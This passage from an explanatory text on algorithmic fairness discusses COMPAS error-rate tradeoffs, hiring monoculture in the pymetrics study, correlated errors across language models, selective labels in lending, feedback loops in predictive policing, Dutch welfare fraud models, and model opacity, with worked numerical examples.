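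If a score is calibrated for every group, the records are sound and the base rates differ, some difference in error rates is unavoidable until predictions improve. Retraining the model to remove that difference will make something else unequal. The gap in COMPAS's error rates may be partly unavoidable for this reason, but nobody can say how much of it is, because there are doubts about the arrest records.

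Which errors matter most depends on what happens to the people the model flags. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* suggests equal false negative rates for a screening test that leads to a second look, equal false positive rates for detention, and calibration for a risk score that a doctor interprets. Chouldechova points out that some risk scores are meant to direct help to people, so a high score benefits them and a false positive does much less harm.

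Courts have not made this choice for COMPAS. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), Wisconsin's Supreme Court allowed judges to consider the score at sentencing. But it required the reports they receive to warn that some studies had raised questions about whether COMPAS disproportionately rates minority offenders as high risk (*How May U.S. Courts Scrutinize Their Recidivism Risk Assessment Tools?*, 2025). Judges must still decide how much weight to give that warning.

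The choice also affects where the threshold should be. Chouldechova cites estimates that missing a reoffender is anywhere from 2.6 to more than 15 times as bad as wrongly flagging someone. Someone who accepts 2.6 should flag everyone with a risk above 28%, and someone who accepts 15 should flag everyone above about 6%. More data on defendants would make the risk estimates more accurate, but it would not settle how much jail time for people who would not have reoffended is justified to prevent one crime.

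## How does one fault reach the same people again and again?

Suppose a million capable people each apply to the same ten employers, and each employer has a 30% chance of wrongly rejecting a capable applicant. If the employers' errors are independent, about six people will be rejected by all ten (0.3¹⁰ × 1,000,000). If the employers all use one model that always gives the same person the same answer, about 300,000 will be rejected by all ten. Each employer's error rate is 30% in both cases, so an employer that checked only its own decisions would see no difference.

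Algorithmic monoculture is when many decision-makers rely on the same or similar algorithms. Systemic rejection is when every decision-maker a person applies to rejects them. Most real cases fall between the two extremes above, because employers more often buy similar models than identical ones.

### Better for each firm, worse for both

A firm has good reason to use a shared algorithm that is more accurate than its own, but Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan showed in 2021 that firms can end up worse off if they all do so. In their model, as restated in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026), two firms hire one person each, in random order, and each firm can use either its own algorithm or a more accurate one available to both.

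An invented example shows how this can go wrong. Two firms each hire one person from the same three applicants, who are worth 100, 60 and 40 to either firm. Each firm's own algorithm ranks them correctly 80% of the time and otherwise puts the best applicant last, leaving the other two in order. A vendor's algorithm makes the same mistake only 8% of the time. The table gives the average value of the person each firm hires.

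| Firm 1 uses | Firm 2 uses | Firm 1's hire | Firm 2's hire |
|---|---|---|---|
| its own | its own | 78.8 | 78.8 |
| the vendor's | its own | 81.9 | 77.1 |
| the vendor's | the vendor's | 77.6 | 77.6 |

Each firm does better by buying the vendor's algorithm, whatever the other firm does, but if both buy it, both do worse than if neither had. When the firms use separate algorithms, the second usually hires the best applicant if the first overlooks her, so she goes without a job only 4% of the time (the 20% chance that the first firm overlooks her times the 20% chance that the second does). When both use the vendor's algorithm, the second firm repeats the first one's mistake, and she goes without a job 8% of the time.

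Kleinberg and Raghavan proved, under some plausible assumptions, that however accurate the firms' own algorithms are, some more accurate shared algorithm has this effect. Not every shared algorithm does, though. In the example, a vendor whose algorithm made the mistake less than 4% of the time would leave both firms better off.

### How separate models come to share an error

Firms can also make the same mistakes without sharing a model. Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026), in *Monoculture Robust Learning*, study models trained separately on the same data. Suppose one person in a thousand belongs to a small group of qualified applicants with unusual records, and the data set contains 1,000 people. There is about a 37% chance (0.999^1,000) that it includes nobody from the group. In that case, the data contain no evidence that such people are qualified, and every model trained on the data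 may reject the whole group.

If ten firms each collected 1,000 records of their own, the chance that all ten sets lacked the group would be about 1 in 22,000. The chance would be the same for one shared set of 10,000 records. In this case, more data helps whether or not the firms share it. These figures are optimistic, because a real model would probably need more than one example to learn from.

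Other errors come from random choices during training, like the seeds that made the 50 image classifiers trained by D'Amour and colleagues behave differently on degraded photographs. If a model gets a person wrong with some seeds and right with others, firms can use copies trained with different seeds so that they don't all fail that person. Cohen and colleagues prove that, for certain stable training methods, the chance that every copy fails the person falls exponentially with the number of copies. Clients don't get this protection if their vendor sells them all the same copy.

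Outcome homogenization occurs when different systems give the same person the same result more often than independent systems would. Bommasani and colleagues introduced a measure of it in 2022 and suggested that shared components, such as training data or a common base model, make it worse. Testing this on real hiring decisions required records of the same people applying to many employers.

### Four million job applications

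For *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) got those records from pymetrics, a company whose software screens job applicants. The data cover 4,197,168 applications by 3,372,132 people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers, from December 2018 to December 2022. Pymetrics could ask the researchers to remove confidential information but could not veto their findings.

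Applicants play 12 or 16 short online games that are meant to measure traits such as planning ability and willingness to take risks. For each client, pymetrics trains a model to distinguish at least 50 of the client's current employees in a role from random people in the pymetrics database. The model therefore predicts how much an applicant plays like those employees, which is a proxy for how well the applicant would do the job. A score above 0.5 counts as a recommendation.

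On average, the models did not recommend 41.8% of applications. Bommasani and colleagues treated these as rejections, because positions received 2,404 applications on average and employers were unlikely to look at people the software had not recommended. They had no data on whom employers interviewed or hired.

Forty-two models were used for positions at more than one company, so a few people got the same score from two employers. Much more often, the models differed but used the same game results, because pymetrics stores a person's results and reuses them for up to 330 days. Someone who plays badly one afternoon can therefore be scored on those results at every pymetrics client they apply to for most of a year.

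### What the pooled figures hid

US regulators use the four-fifths rule to check hiring procedures for adverse impact. They divide the rate at which a procedure selects one group by the highest rate for any group. If the ratio is below 0.8 and the difference is statistically significant, the procedure may warrant an investigation. For example, a procedure that selects 60% of white applicants and 45% of Black applicants has a ratio of 0.75.

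Across all positions, pymetrics' models recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants, a ratio of 0.90. No racial group's ratio fell below 0.8. Pymetrics' researchers had earlier pooled their data in the same way and reached the same conclusion. But US guidelines apply the 0.8 test to each job, so Bommasani and colleagues repeated it for each position with enough applicants who had stated their race.

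| Group | Recommended overall | Positions with adverse impact | Share of the group's applications that went to those positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 52.5% | 82 of 772 (10.62%) | 25.87% |
| Asian | 53.3% | 47 of 883 (5.32%) | 14.74% |
| Hispanic | 56.8% | 6 of 748 (0.80%) | 1.56% |
| White | 58.3% | 4 of 877 (0.46%) | 0.82% |

The researchers could test 772 of the 1,746 positions for Black applicants, and the 10.62% is a share of those 772. When tested individually, 136 positions failed. Some will fail by chance when there are hundreds of tests, so the researchers applied a standard correction, which left 82. These positions attracted many applicants, and 30.70% of Black applicants applied to at least one of them. If Black and Asian applicants to the affected positions had been recommended as often as the most recommended group, another 11,513 applications from Black applicants and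 29,320 from Asian applicants would have gone forward.

Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* uses warehouse and finance jobs to show how pooling results across jobs can hide such gaps. Suppose 1,000 Black and 1,000 white people apply for each kind of job. A model recommends 660 Black and 540 white applicants for the warehouse jobs, but 400 Black and 600 white applicants for the finance jobs. The ratio for finance is 0.67, well below the limit. Across both jobs, the model recommends 1,060 Black and 1,140 white applicants, a ratio of 0.93, so the vendor passes.

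In the pymetrics data, only four positions had adverse impact against white applicants. So the pooled figures probably hid the bad positions mainly because they were mixed with many that had small gaps, and less because large gaps in opposite directions cancelled out. Grouping positions by occupation still hid most of the problem. Computing and mathematical jobs as a group had a ratio of 0.81 for Black applicants, just above the limit, but 8 of the 48 positions failed the test even after the correction.

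The result was worse for Black women, as it was in several of the facial recognition tests. Nearly 44% of their applications went to positions where the model had an adverse impact on Black women, measured against the combination of race and sex it recommended most.

These gaps remained even though Pymetrics tries to remove bias from each model before using it and applicants do not give their names to the games. In an interview with Smith (2026), in *Q&A*, Sarah Bana, one of the researchers, guesses that some of the behaviour the games pick up stands in for race. For example, one game measures risk tolerance by having people pop balloons, and a person who has been poor may approach risk differently from one who has never missed a meal. The models may also learn from employees who are not very diverse. Bana stresses that the study has no causal evidence. Another possibility is distribution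 shift, since a model that treats groups evenly in the vendor's development data may not do so among the people who apply for a particular job.

Adverse impact is a reason to investigate an employer, but it does not by itself show that the employer broke the law or that the model misjudged anyone. Bommasani and colleagues had no independent measure of who was suited to each job, so they could not tell how much of a gap came from bad predictions. They also could not find out whether another procedure would have met the employer's needs with a smaller gap.

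About 60% of applicants did not state their race. The researchers expect that they undercounted the people affected, because they could not count these applicants or test positions where too few applicants had stated their race. That seems right for the number of people, but the percentages could be too high or too low if applicants who stated their race differed from those who did not. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Largest study of AI hiring algorithms to date finds ‘clear racial disparities’* that Harver, which now owns pymetrics, did not respond to a request for comment.

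### Rejected everywhere

Of the people who applied to four positions, 10% got no recommendation, as did 4% of those who applied to ten. If every position had independently rejected 41.8% of applicants, the figures would have been about 3% and 0.02%. This comparison is rough because some positions rejected more people than others. But when Bommasani and colleagues accounted for the rejection rate of each position a person had applied to, systemic rejection was still significantly more common than independence predicted, whatever the number of applications.

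Judging by the two percentages, each extra application helped little. Between four applications and ten, the share of people with no recommendation fell by about 14% per additional application. If the decisions had been independent, with a 41.8% rejection rate, the share would have fallen by about 58% each time.

Only 522 people in the data sent exactly ten applications, so the 4% is about 21 people. The 522 may also be unusual. People tend to stop applying once they find a job, so earlier employers had already rejected many of those who reached ten applications. This would raise the rate of systemic rejection even if the models had nothing in common.

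For comparison, Bommasani and colleagues used an experiment by Kline and colleagues, who sent about 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large US companies between 2019 and 2021 and recorded which applications got a call or message back. The companies screened applicants in various ways. Bommasani's team treated applications with the same name and other key details as coming from one person, and counted how many people got no response from any company. Among people with ten applications, 3.2% got no response, compared with the 6.4% expected if the companies had decided independently. Among those with 13, 3.8% got no response, compared with an expected 2.8%. Across the whole data set, the differences from the expected rates were no larger than chance would produce.

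This is weaker evidence about monoculture than it looks. To measure discrimination, Kline and colleagues designed the applications to be about equally attractive, apart from traits such as race and age. Real applicants differ in suitability, so employers who judge them separately will often agree about who is weak.

Suppose ten employers decide independently, and each has a 10% chance of rejecting a strong applicant and a 50% chance of rejecting a weak one. If half the applicants are strong, the average rejection rate is still 30%, as in the opening arithmetic. But about 490 applicants in a million would now get rejections from all ten employers, instead of 6, even though none of the employers share an algorithm. Differences in applicants' suitability could also explain some of the correlation in the pymetrics data. Without a measure of suitability, the researchers cannot separate the effect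 of those differences from the effect of shared errors.

The comparison also shows that systemic rejection can come from high rejection rates as well as from correlation. Roughly the same share of people with ten applications were rejected every time in both data sets, but the employers in Kline and colleagues' study rejected about three-quarters of applications, while pymetrics' models rejected well under half.

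### How many applications would it take?

The researchers then asked what would have happened if people had applied more widely. They could find out because a fixed model always gives the same answer for the same game results. Pymetrics ran 495 models on a random sample of applicants and got usable results for 939 people. Since the sample was random and every model scored every person, people who kept applying after rejections could not distort the result.

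No one was rejected by all 495 models, and even the least successful person got recommendations from 52 of them, or about 11%. But that person would have had about a one-in-three chance of being rejected by all of ten models picked at random, and still about a 6% chance with 25.

Nobody applies for every job, so the researchers also simulated a more realistic search. For each person, they took the models for the positions that person had applied to and added every model that had screened at least one of the same applicants. They then drew varying numbers of models at random from this set, which averaged 145 models per person. The share of people with no recommendation fell below 0.1% after 25 applications each, compared with 10 if the models' decisions had been independent.

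The figure of 25 is uncertain, because 0.1% of 939 is about one person. The gap between the simulated result and what independent decisions would produce is better evidence that the models tend to reject the same people, though it doesn't show that those rejections were wrong. A recommendation only gets an applicant as far as human review, so getting an interview would take still more applications.

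All these results come from one vendor, whose games are very different from software that reads résumés. The data end in 2022, so they cannot show how pymetrics' models behave now.

### Do language models make the same mistakes?

Employers who use different vendors may still get correlated decisions if the vendors build on similar language models, the systems behind chatbots. Kim and colleagues tested for this in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). They took multiple-choice questions that two models had both answered wrong and counted how often the models had chosen the same wrong answer. With four options, two models that picked among the three wrong answers at random would agree a third of the time.

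Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, show how much the result depends on what counts as independent. Garg and Raghavan have a stake in the earlier work, since Garg co-wrote the 2025 paper and Raghavan helped develop the 2021 model of the two firms. Suppose two models each answer 80% of questions correctly. If their errors are independent, they should both be right on 64% of questions and both wrong on 4%, so they should succeed or fail together on 68%. Now suppose half the questions are easy and both models always get them right, while each model has a 60% chance of getting a hard question right. Both are still 80% accurate, but they now succeed or fail together on 76% of questions, even though their errors on the hard questions are independent.

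Jo and colleagues reanalysed two of the data sets that Kim and colleagues had used, one with 72 language models and one with 451. When they accounted for the difficulty of each question, the apparent correlation shrank greatly, and for some pairs of models it went from strongly positive to slightly negative.

But nobody had measured the difficulty independently. The researchers inferred it from how many models got each question wrong, so if all the models share a fault, the questions that expose it look hard. They showed this with models trained to predict people's incomes from US census data. When they analysed only random forests, a family of similar models, they found almost no excess correlation. The excess appeared once they added other kinds of model that got different cases wrong. The same happened when they started with only OpenAI's language models and then added models from other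 companies. They also proved that a sufficiently flexible idea of difficulty can account for any amount of agreement between models.

Ten systems may reject the same person because they share training data or because her case is hard for all of them. The cause makes little difference to her, but it matters more when someone is looking for a remedy. If her case is hard only for one family of models, another kind of model may judge her correctly. If it is hard for any model or person to judge, buying from a different vendor will not help much. If human reviewers find the case easy, that is good evidence that the difficulty lies in the models.

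Shared errors also appear in forecasting. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked three models that have since been superseded (GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro) for the probability of a "yes" on 568 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus whose answers were already known. The correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.77, and was almost the same after Spiro excluded questions whose answers the models had probably seen in training.

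That figure exaggerates how similar the models are. Spiro calculated each error by subtracting the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no) from the forecast, so both errors in a pair contain the same outcome. If two forecasters each picked a random number between 30% and 70% for every question, and half the answers turned out to be yes, their errors would have a correlation of about 0.95, even though their forecasts were unrelated. Calculating the correlation separately for questions that ended in yes and questions that ended in no would remove this effect.

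The direction of the errors is better evidence of a shared fault. All three models overestimated the chance of "yes", by 7 to 14 percentage points on average. Spiro suggests that overlapping training text and similar fine-tuning methods may explain why models from different companies make similar errors.

Spiro also checked whether human forecasters had picked up the models' biases after the release of ChatGPT. On 179 questions that were open before and after the release, the crowd's forecasts moved towards the models' answers, but no more than could be explained by both moving towards the truth. The test had only about a 23% chance of detecting an effect as small as the one Spiro estimated, so it is weak evidence that people were unaffected. The forecasters were also Metaculus users, who forecast far better than the models did and may be less inclined than most people to copy them.

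### The case for a shared algorithm

Hedden and Raghavan argue that critics have overstated the harm from monoculture. Their main argument is that sharing an algorithm doesn't change the number of jobs. If 100 people apply for 90 jobs and employers fill them all, ten people end up without one, whether the employers use one algorithm or 90. When employers share an algorithm, the applicant ranked second by the first employer may be the next employer's first choice, because the person ranked above her is no longer available. Using many algorithms can also leave someone unlucky, since a person whom every algorithm ranks second gets no job if each algorithm has a different favourite.

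This is a strong argument against the claim that monoculture must raise unemployment. The arithmetic at the start of this section assumes instead that an employer can pass or reject any number of people. Pymetrics' screening works roughly this way, as does a bank that lends to everyone above a certain score. Hedden and Raghavan accept that, under a fixed threshold, more people get through if the algorithms differ, but they point out that in hiring this would require more jobs.

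Even when the number of jobs is fixed, the choice of algorithm affects who gets them. One biased algorithm shared by all employers can shut out a whole group, whereas several algorithms with different biases may leave some openings for everyone. Hedden and Raghavan agree, but note that if the shared algorithm is known to have no such extreme bias, it cannot exclude a whole group, while a mixture of algorithms still could by chance.

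They also doubt that the same people would lose out year after year, because any decent algorithm should respond to new qualifications and recent work. But Pymetrics' models can use the same stored game results for up to 330 days, and gaining a degree or doing well in a new job during that time does not change those results.

A shared algorithm has advantages. It treats people more consistently than a collection of human recruiters does, and it can be less biased than they are. It may also be easier to check and correct. Bommasani and colleagues could study 156 employers because one vendor held the records for all of them, and a correction to a shared model can reach every employer that uses it. When employers use different algorithms, people who send more applications have an advantage, and Hedden and Raghavan point out that these tend to be people with more money.

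Hedden and Raghavan take the loss of information more seriously. In the example of the two firms, the second algorithm was useful because it could catch the first one's mistake. Firms could keep this benefit by combining many algorithms into one, for example by averaging their scores, and all using the result. Hedden and Raghavan argue that such a combination can do at least as well as the separate algorithms, and often better, but they are unsure whether it is practical. Competing vendors would have to share their models or scores, and averaging would not remove an error common to all the algorithms.

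Whether a shared algorithm does more harm than good therefore depends largely on whether the people it rejects could have done the job. Bana advises employers to let a random sample of applicants past the first stage, whatever the software recommends, and see how they do.

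## Why do the outcomes often fail to reveal the error?

An employer doesn't find out how well the applicants it turned away would have done the job. A bank likewise doesn't find out whether the people it refused would have repaid a loan. Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues (2017) named this difficulty in *The Selective Labels Problem*. Earlier decisions determine whose outcomes can be observed, so the data a bank would use to check its model don't show which refusals were wrong.

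### Loans that nobody made

Suppose a lender gets 1,000 applications from two groups, and 80% of the applicants in each group would repay a loan.

| | Group A | Group B | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved, repaid | 513 | 57 | 570 |
| Approved, defaulted | 27 | 3 | 30 |
| Refused, would have repaid | 127 | 103 | 230 |
| Refused, would have defaulted | 133 | 37 | 170 |
| Share of approved loans repaid | 95% | 95% | 95% |
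| Share of all decisions that were right | 81% | 47% | 74% |

The lender learns the outcomes only of the loans it approves. In both groups, 95% of those loans are repaid, so its decisions look accurate and fair. But the lender has refused 230 people who would have repaid, including 64% of the reliable applicants in group B and 20% of those in group A. It knows that it approves 30% of group B and 68% of group A, but it can't tell from its records whether that gap is a fault, because they would look the same if group B really were riskier.

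The refused applicants are also missing from the data used to train the next model. Group B contributes only 60 examples, all of them people the old model had rated as safe.

D’Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes meeting this problem as a student, while consulting for a company that wanted to automate very small loans. The company had repayment records only for loans that its officers had approved, so it could check whether the AI system would have been right to refuse one of those loans, but not whether it would have been right to approve a loan that an officer had refused. The company could therefore test whether a stricter model would reduce its losses, but not whether a more generous one would find reliable borrowers. D’Amour points out that the visible mistakes mainly cost the lender money, while the invisible ones mainly hurt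 the applicants.

The resulting uncertainty can be large. Suppose a new model would make the same decisions as the lender in the table, except that it would approve 100 of the people the lender refused. Its accuracy could be anywhere from 10 percentage points higher than the lender's, if all 100 would repay, to 10 points lower, if all 100 would default, and the repayment records don't narrow that range.

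Lakkaraju and colleagues partly address this problem with a method they call contraction, which relies on some human decision-makers being more lenient than others. Suppose two judges each get 1,000 similar defendants. The lenient judge releases 900 and the strict one releases 700, of whom 100 fail to return to court. A researcher can use a model to rank the lenient judge's 900 released defendants by risk, remove the 200 ranked riskiest, and count how many of the other 700 failed to return. If the number is below 100, the model does better than the strict judge at the same release rate. The comparison uses only known outcomes, but it gives no information about the 100 people whom even the lenient judge kept in jail.

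Lenders often try to guess the missing outcomes. Kozodoi, Lessmann and Alamgir (2024), in *Fighting Sampling Bias*, tested a method that assigns likely outcomes to some refused applicants and adds them to the training data. They checked it against data from a randomised trial that represented all borrowers and found that it improved the credit models only modestly. They found more promise in correcting the way lenders evaluate models. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) proposes learning from cases in which human experts consistently agree. That seems reasonable if the experts agree because they are skilled, but if loan officers share a prejudice, the model would learn it.

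### Records that follow the patrols

Lending decisions leave gaps in the data. Predictive policing can also add to the data, because the software uses past crime records to decide where officers should patrol, and officers then record crimes in those places. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) analyzes what happens when these new records go back into the model.

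Suppose two districts have the same amount of crime, but the records show 60 incidents in district A and 40 in district B, perhaps because A was policed more heavily in the past. Each day an officer visits the district with more recorded incidents, and the police record only the crimes that the officer finds. Every visit is therefore to A. After another 100 recorded incidents, A has 160 and B still has 40, so A's share of the records has risen from 60% to 80%.

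Ensign and colleagues analysed a milder rule. The officer picks a district at random each day, with the chances in proportion to the records. The next recorded incident then has a 60% chance of being in A, and A's expected share of the records after that incident is

(0.6 × 61 + 0.4 × 60) / 101 = 60%

The expected share stays at 60% however long the process runs. In any one run, the share eventually settles, and in 95% of runs it settles between about 50% and 69%. So under this rule the error usually does not grow much, but more data does not correct it. Small starting numbers make the result much less predictable. Starting with 6 and 4 recorded incidents instead of 60 and 40 would widen the range to about 30% to 86%.

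If crime rates differ even slightly between two districts, the model eventually sends every patrol to the one with the higher rate. Ensign and colleagues give the example of an officer who has a 10% chance of finding a crime on a visit to one district and an 11% chance in the other. If patrols were proportional to crime, the second district would get only 52% of them. The shift to a single district can take a very long time, though. If both districts started with 50 recorded incidents, the second would typically have only about 62% of the records after 16,000 incidents.

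The researchers correct for this by discarding a larger share of the records from places the police visit more often. In the example with equal crime, suppose each visit produces one record, and 60 of every 100 visits are to A and 40 are to B. The police keep 40% of A's new records and 60% of B's, which leaves 24 from each, so the model can learn that the districts have equal crime.

Crimes that residents report also weaken the loop, because people can report a crime no matter where the patrols are. Of two districts in Oakland, California, the one with more crime should have received 56.7% of the patrols. In the researchers' simulation, the model sent every patrol there if it learned only from crimes that officers discovered. If reported and discovered crimes had equal weight, the researchers' formula would send about 60% of patrols there. This estimate assumes that residents report crime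 equally well everywhere.

### The Oakland study and its critics

The Oakland data came from *To predict and serve?* (Lum and Isaac, 2016), which compared police records of drug crime with estimates of drug use. The researchers made these estimates by combining a national health survey with an artificial population that matched the city's demographics. They estimated that drug use was fairly even across Oakland. But two mostly non-white, low-income areas had about 200 times as many drug arrests as the areas outside them.

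The researchers then ran a published algorithm from PredPol, a large US vendor, on the police records for every day of 2011. It would have targeted Black people at roughly twice the rate of white people, although estimated drug use was about the same. This disparity came from the existing records alone, before any feedback. To study feedback, Lum and Isaac added 20% to the number of crimes observed wherever the algorithm sent patrols, and fed the extra crimes back into the algorithm. It then predicted that a growing share of crime would occur in the areas it was already targeting. The 20% was an assumption, so the simulation shows what would happen if patrols found more crime, not whether they do.

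Critics objected that PredPol does not predict drug crime, and that people do not always use drugs where they live. Lum replied to both points in the Human Rights Data Analysis Group's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*. The researchers chose drugs because a health survey offered an independent comparison, and about 65% of the recorded incidents were for possession, not selling. She also argued that the feedback result does not depend on the estimates of drug use.

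*Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, 2018) raises a more serious objection. Most systems of this kind use crimes that the public reports, such as burglary and robbery, so any feedback would send police to places where residents are asking for them. This makes the loop in the drug simulation less likely for burglary, but it doesn't make the records complete. In a simulation based on Bogotá, models trained on victims' reports predicted too few hotspots in districts where victims were less likely to report crimes (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026, *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing*). People in those districts would get too little protection, and unreported crimes against them would not show up as errors.

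Brantingham and colleagues also had results from a field experiment in three divisions of the Los Angeles police. Each day, officers received a map of 20 places to patrol, and chance determined whether it was an algorithm's map or a police analyst's. The ethnic mix of the people they arrested did not differ significantly between algorithm days and analyst days. Officers made about twice as many arrests in the places the algorithm chose as in those the analysts chose, but not more arrests per recorded crime.

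This is good evidence that the algorithm did not quickly make arrests more unequal than the analysts' choices did, but only weak evidence about feedback, because the two methods took turns in the same divisions and each experiment lasted less than a year. The comparison also can't show whether the analysts' choices were fair. If officers record more crime wherever they patrol, dividing arrests by recorded crime could hide part of the effect.

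*Algorithmic Policing* (Jabri, 2023) examined the mechanism more directly, in a US jurisdiction of more than a million people that used PredPol. In November 2019, the software began to include residential and commercial burglary in its predictions, which changed the places shown on officers' maps. PredPol kept calculating the old list in the background, so Jabri could compare places on that list before the change, when officers were told to patrol them, with places on it afterwards, when they were not.

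Patrols reduced serious property and violent crime by about 3 crimes per 1,000 targeted boxes, each 500 feet square. There were signs that they increased recorded traffic incidents. Racial gaps in arrests also widened for both traffic incidents and serious violent crime. The gap for serious violent crime widened because arrests of white people fell.

Jabri concludes that the direction of the feedback depends on the type of crime. If patrols deter burglars, recorded crime in the area falls and the software sends fewer officers. But patrols may also find traffic or drug offences that would otherwise go unrecorded, which raises recorded crime and leads the software to send more officers. The PredPol system she studied used burglary, robbery, assault and similar crimes, so its feedback may have been at least partly self-correcting. A system trained on drug arrests would be much more likely to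 behave like the Oakland simulation.

Replacing the software with an older method would not necessarily help. Semsar and colleagues simulated 300 days of policing in Baltimore and found similar feedback in traditional hot-spot policing, which sends officers to places with many past crimes. Predictive policing was fairer and more accurate over that period, but its bias grew faster. When trained on all crime records from 2018 and 2019, some models sent more officers to white neighbourhoods, the reverse of the pattern in Oakland. A city would therefore have to use its own records to test for the problem.

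### Welfare investigations

Welfare agencies that look for fraud know the outcome only for people they have investigated, and they then use a model trained on those cases to help choose whom to investigate next. O'Sullivan (2026) argues in *How Algorithmic Systems Automate Inequality* that such records over-represent the groups officials have watched most closely, so a model may rate people in those groups as higher risk because of that past attention.

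His main example is the Dutch childcare benefits affair, in which the tax authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of families of fraud. According to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), the authority used a model that gave each application a risk score. The model had learned from past applications that officials had classed as correct or incorrect, and its inputs included whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. An official then reviewed the highest-scoring applications without knowing why the model had picked them.

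The model influenced whom officials checked, but it did not set the penalties. For years the authority read the law as requiring parents to repay a full year's benefit over a small mistake, such as a missing signature or an unpaid part of their own contribution. The country's highest administrative court supported this reading until 2019, and some families owed tens of thousands of euros. Officials also stopped payments to whole groups of parents because they suspected a childminding agency. It is therefore unclear how many false accusations began with a risk score, and even a perfectly fair score would have exposed families to a very harsh system.

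Those rules also made errors harder to see. If a family could not produce every document, officials could count the suspicion as correct. The agency's own results would then have looked like evidence that its checks worked. Parents, a lawyer, the national ombudsman, journalists and members of parliament brought the affair to light. A parliamentary inquiry reported in December 2020, and the government resigned the next month.

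From 2017 to 2021, Rotterdam used a model to decide which of its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients to investigate. Lighthouse Reports and WIRED obtained the model and its training data for *Inside the Suspicion Machine* (2023). The model used 315 inputs, including age, sex, Dutch language skills and caseworkers' impressions. Its training labels came from 12,707 past investigations and did not separate deliberate fraud from honest mistakes. When the journalists varied the inputs, they found that being a woman, having children or speaking little Dutch could raise a person's score.

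A high score could lead to questions about a person's bank account or a visit to their home. The model selected people for investigation, and officials decided how intrusive to be and whether to cut benefits. The city's audit office warned in 2021 that the results could be biased, and the city stopped using the model that year. Changing the inputs would not have supplied outcomes for people nobody had investigated. Amsterdam's later attempt at a fair welfare model, which journalists examined in 2025, was also trained on past investigations.

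### What random checks would cost

The most direct way to find the missing errors is to choose some cases at random. A welfare agency can investigate a random sample of recipients alongside those the model selects. If it finds problems just as often in the random sample, the model isn't helping. If it finds that immigrants in the sample break the rules no more often than others but get much higher scores, the model is probably unfair to them. This assumes investigators judge everyone the same way, because their decisions determine who is recorded as breaking the rules.

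Random selection can still use the model's predictions. *Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection* (2025) says that insurers usually investigate the claims that look most suspicious, which can teach a model the wrong signs of fraud. The paper recommends choosing claims at random, with each claim's chance proportional to its predicted risk. If an insurer can investigate one of ten claims, a claim with 30% of the total predicted risk has a 30% chance of being chosen, and one with 2% has a 2% chance. The paper's simulations suggest that a model trained this way learns correctly over time, but the paper doesn't prove it.

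A lender can test its decisions by approving some applicants it would normally refuse. Suppose a larger lender with the same proportions as in the table approved 50 of these applicants from each group, chosen at random. About 37 from group B would repay, compared with about 24 from group A. That gap would be strong evidence that the lender had been too strict with group B. The other 39 or so borrowers would default. If each default cost $500, the test would cost about $19,500, less the interest from the 61 who repaid.

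Lenders can reduce the cost by testing people just below the threshold. One South African lender did this by asking loan officers to approve randomly selected applicants whom they had narrowly rejected. But this reveals little about people far below the threshold, who may include most of a misjudged group. Another approach is for a lender to start out lenient and become stricter as it collects outcomes. *Decision-Making Under Selective Labels* (2021) shows that this is the best policy in the simplest case, which ignores differences between applicants.

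An organisation may lose little by randomising only a few decisions. *JUBILEE* (2026) simulated debt collection with populations of a million borrowers and found that making 8% of decisions exploratory for nine months lowered the system's average score by about 0.5%. The score differs from the amount of money collected, and the study did not measure the full effect on cash.

Other people may suffer more from such experiments. A borrower who defaults on an experimental loan can end up in debt, and a random check on a welfare recipient can subject someone who has done nothing wrong to an intrusive interview. An agency can limit that harm by starting with documents it already holds and continuing payments during the check. In bail decisions, releasing randomly chosen defendants whom judges consider dangerous could put the public at risk. Courts can compare lenient and strict judges instead,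 but this provides no outcomes for defendants whom every judge would detain.

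## Why may the people who built a system be unable to say why it fails?

If a lender approves a few applicants at random, their repayments may reveal that its model misjudges group B, but not what in the model causes the mistakes. Some developers know the cause and keep it secret, while others don't know it even though they have the code, the training data and every number in the model.

### Kinds of opacity

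Researchers call a system opaque when people cannot find out why it gave the output it did. In *How the Machine 'Thinks'* (2016), the sociologist Jenna Burrell traced opacity to secrecy, a lack of technical skill, and a mismatch between how a model computes and how people reason. Publishing a model ends the secrecy, and hiring an expert can make up for missing skill, but neither does much to reduce the mismatch.

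COMPAS, the reoffending score, is opaque mainly because its formula is secret. Rudin (2018) writes in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that experts designed it by hand, and that its documentation suggests people could follow the formula if the company published it. Some defendants and lawyers would still need a statistician's help. The secrecy also affects judges, who have to allow for the seriousness of the current crime themselves because the score ignores it. Rudin thinks many may not know this.

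The journalists who obtained Rotterdam's welfare model had the skill to analyze it, but they still had to vary its inputs to learn which ones mattered.

*In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2026) uses two terms from Anders Søgaard for what experts may be unable to explain. Training opacity means they can't say how the training data produced the numbers inside the model. Inference opacity means they can't say why a particular input leads to a particular output. A short list of rules learned from a million records could have training opacity without inference opacity, because anyone could see which rule flagged a person but couldn't tell which records led the computer to choose that rule.

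### When each party sees only a part

Even a simple model can be hard to explain if one organisation builds it, another buys it and a third enters the data. COMPAS uses more than 130 factors. Rudin points out that if clerks get 1% of the entries wrong, more than half of all forms will contain an error. With exactly 130 entries and independent errors, 73% of forms would contain at least one (1 − 0.99^130). Only the company knows the formula, but it doesn't see the clerks' errors, and the judge sees only the score.

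The sepsis model had a similar problem. Its developer had the records, but recognising what an antibiotic order meant required knowledge of how the wards worked.

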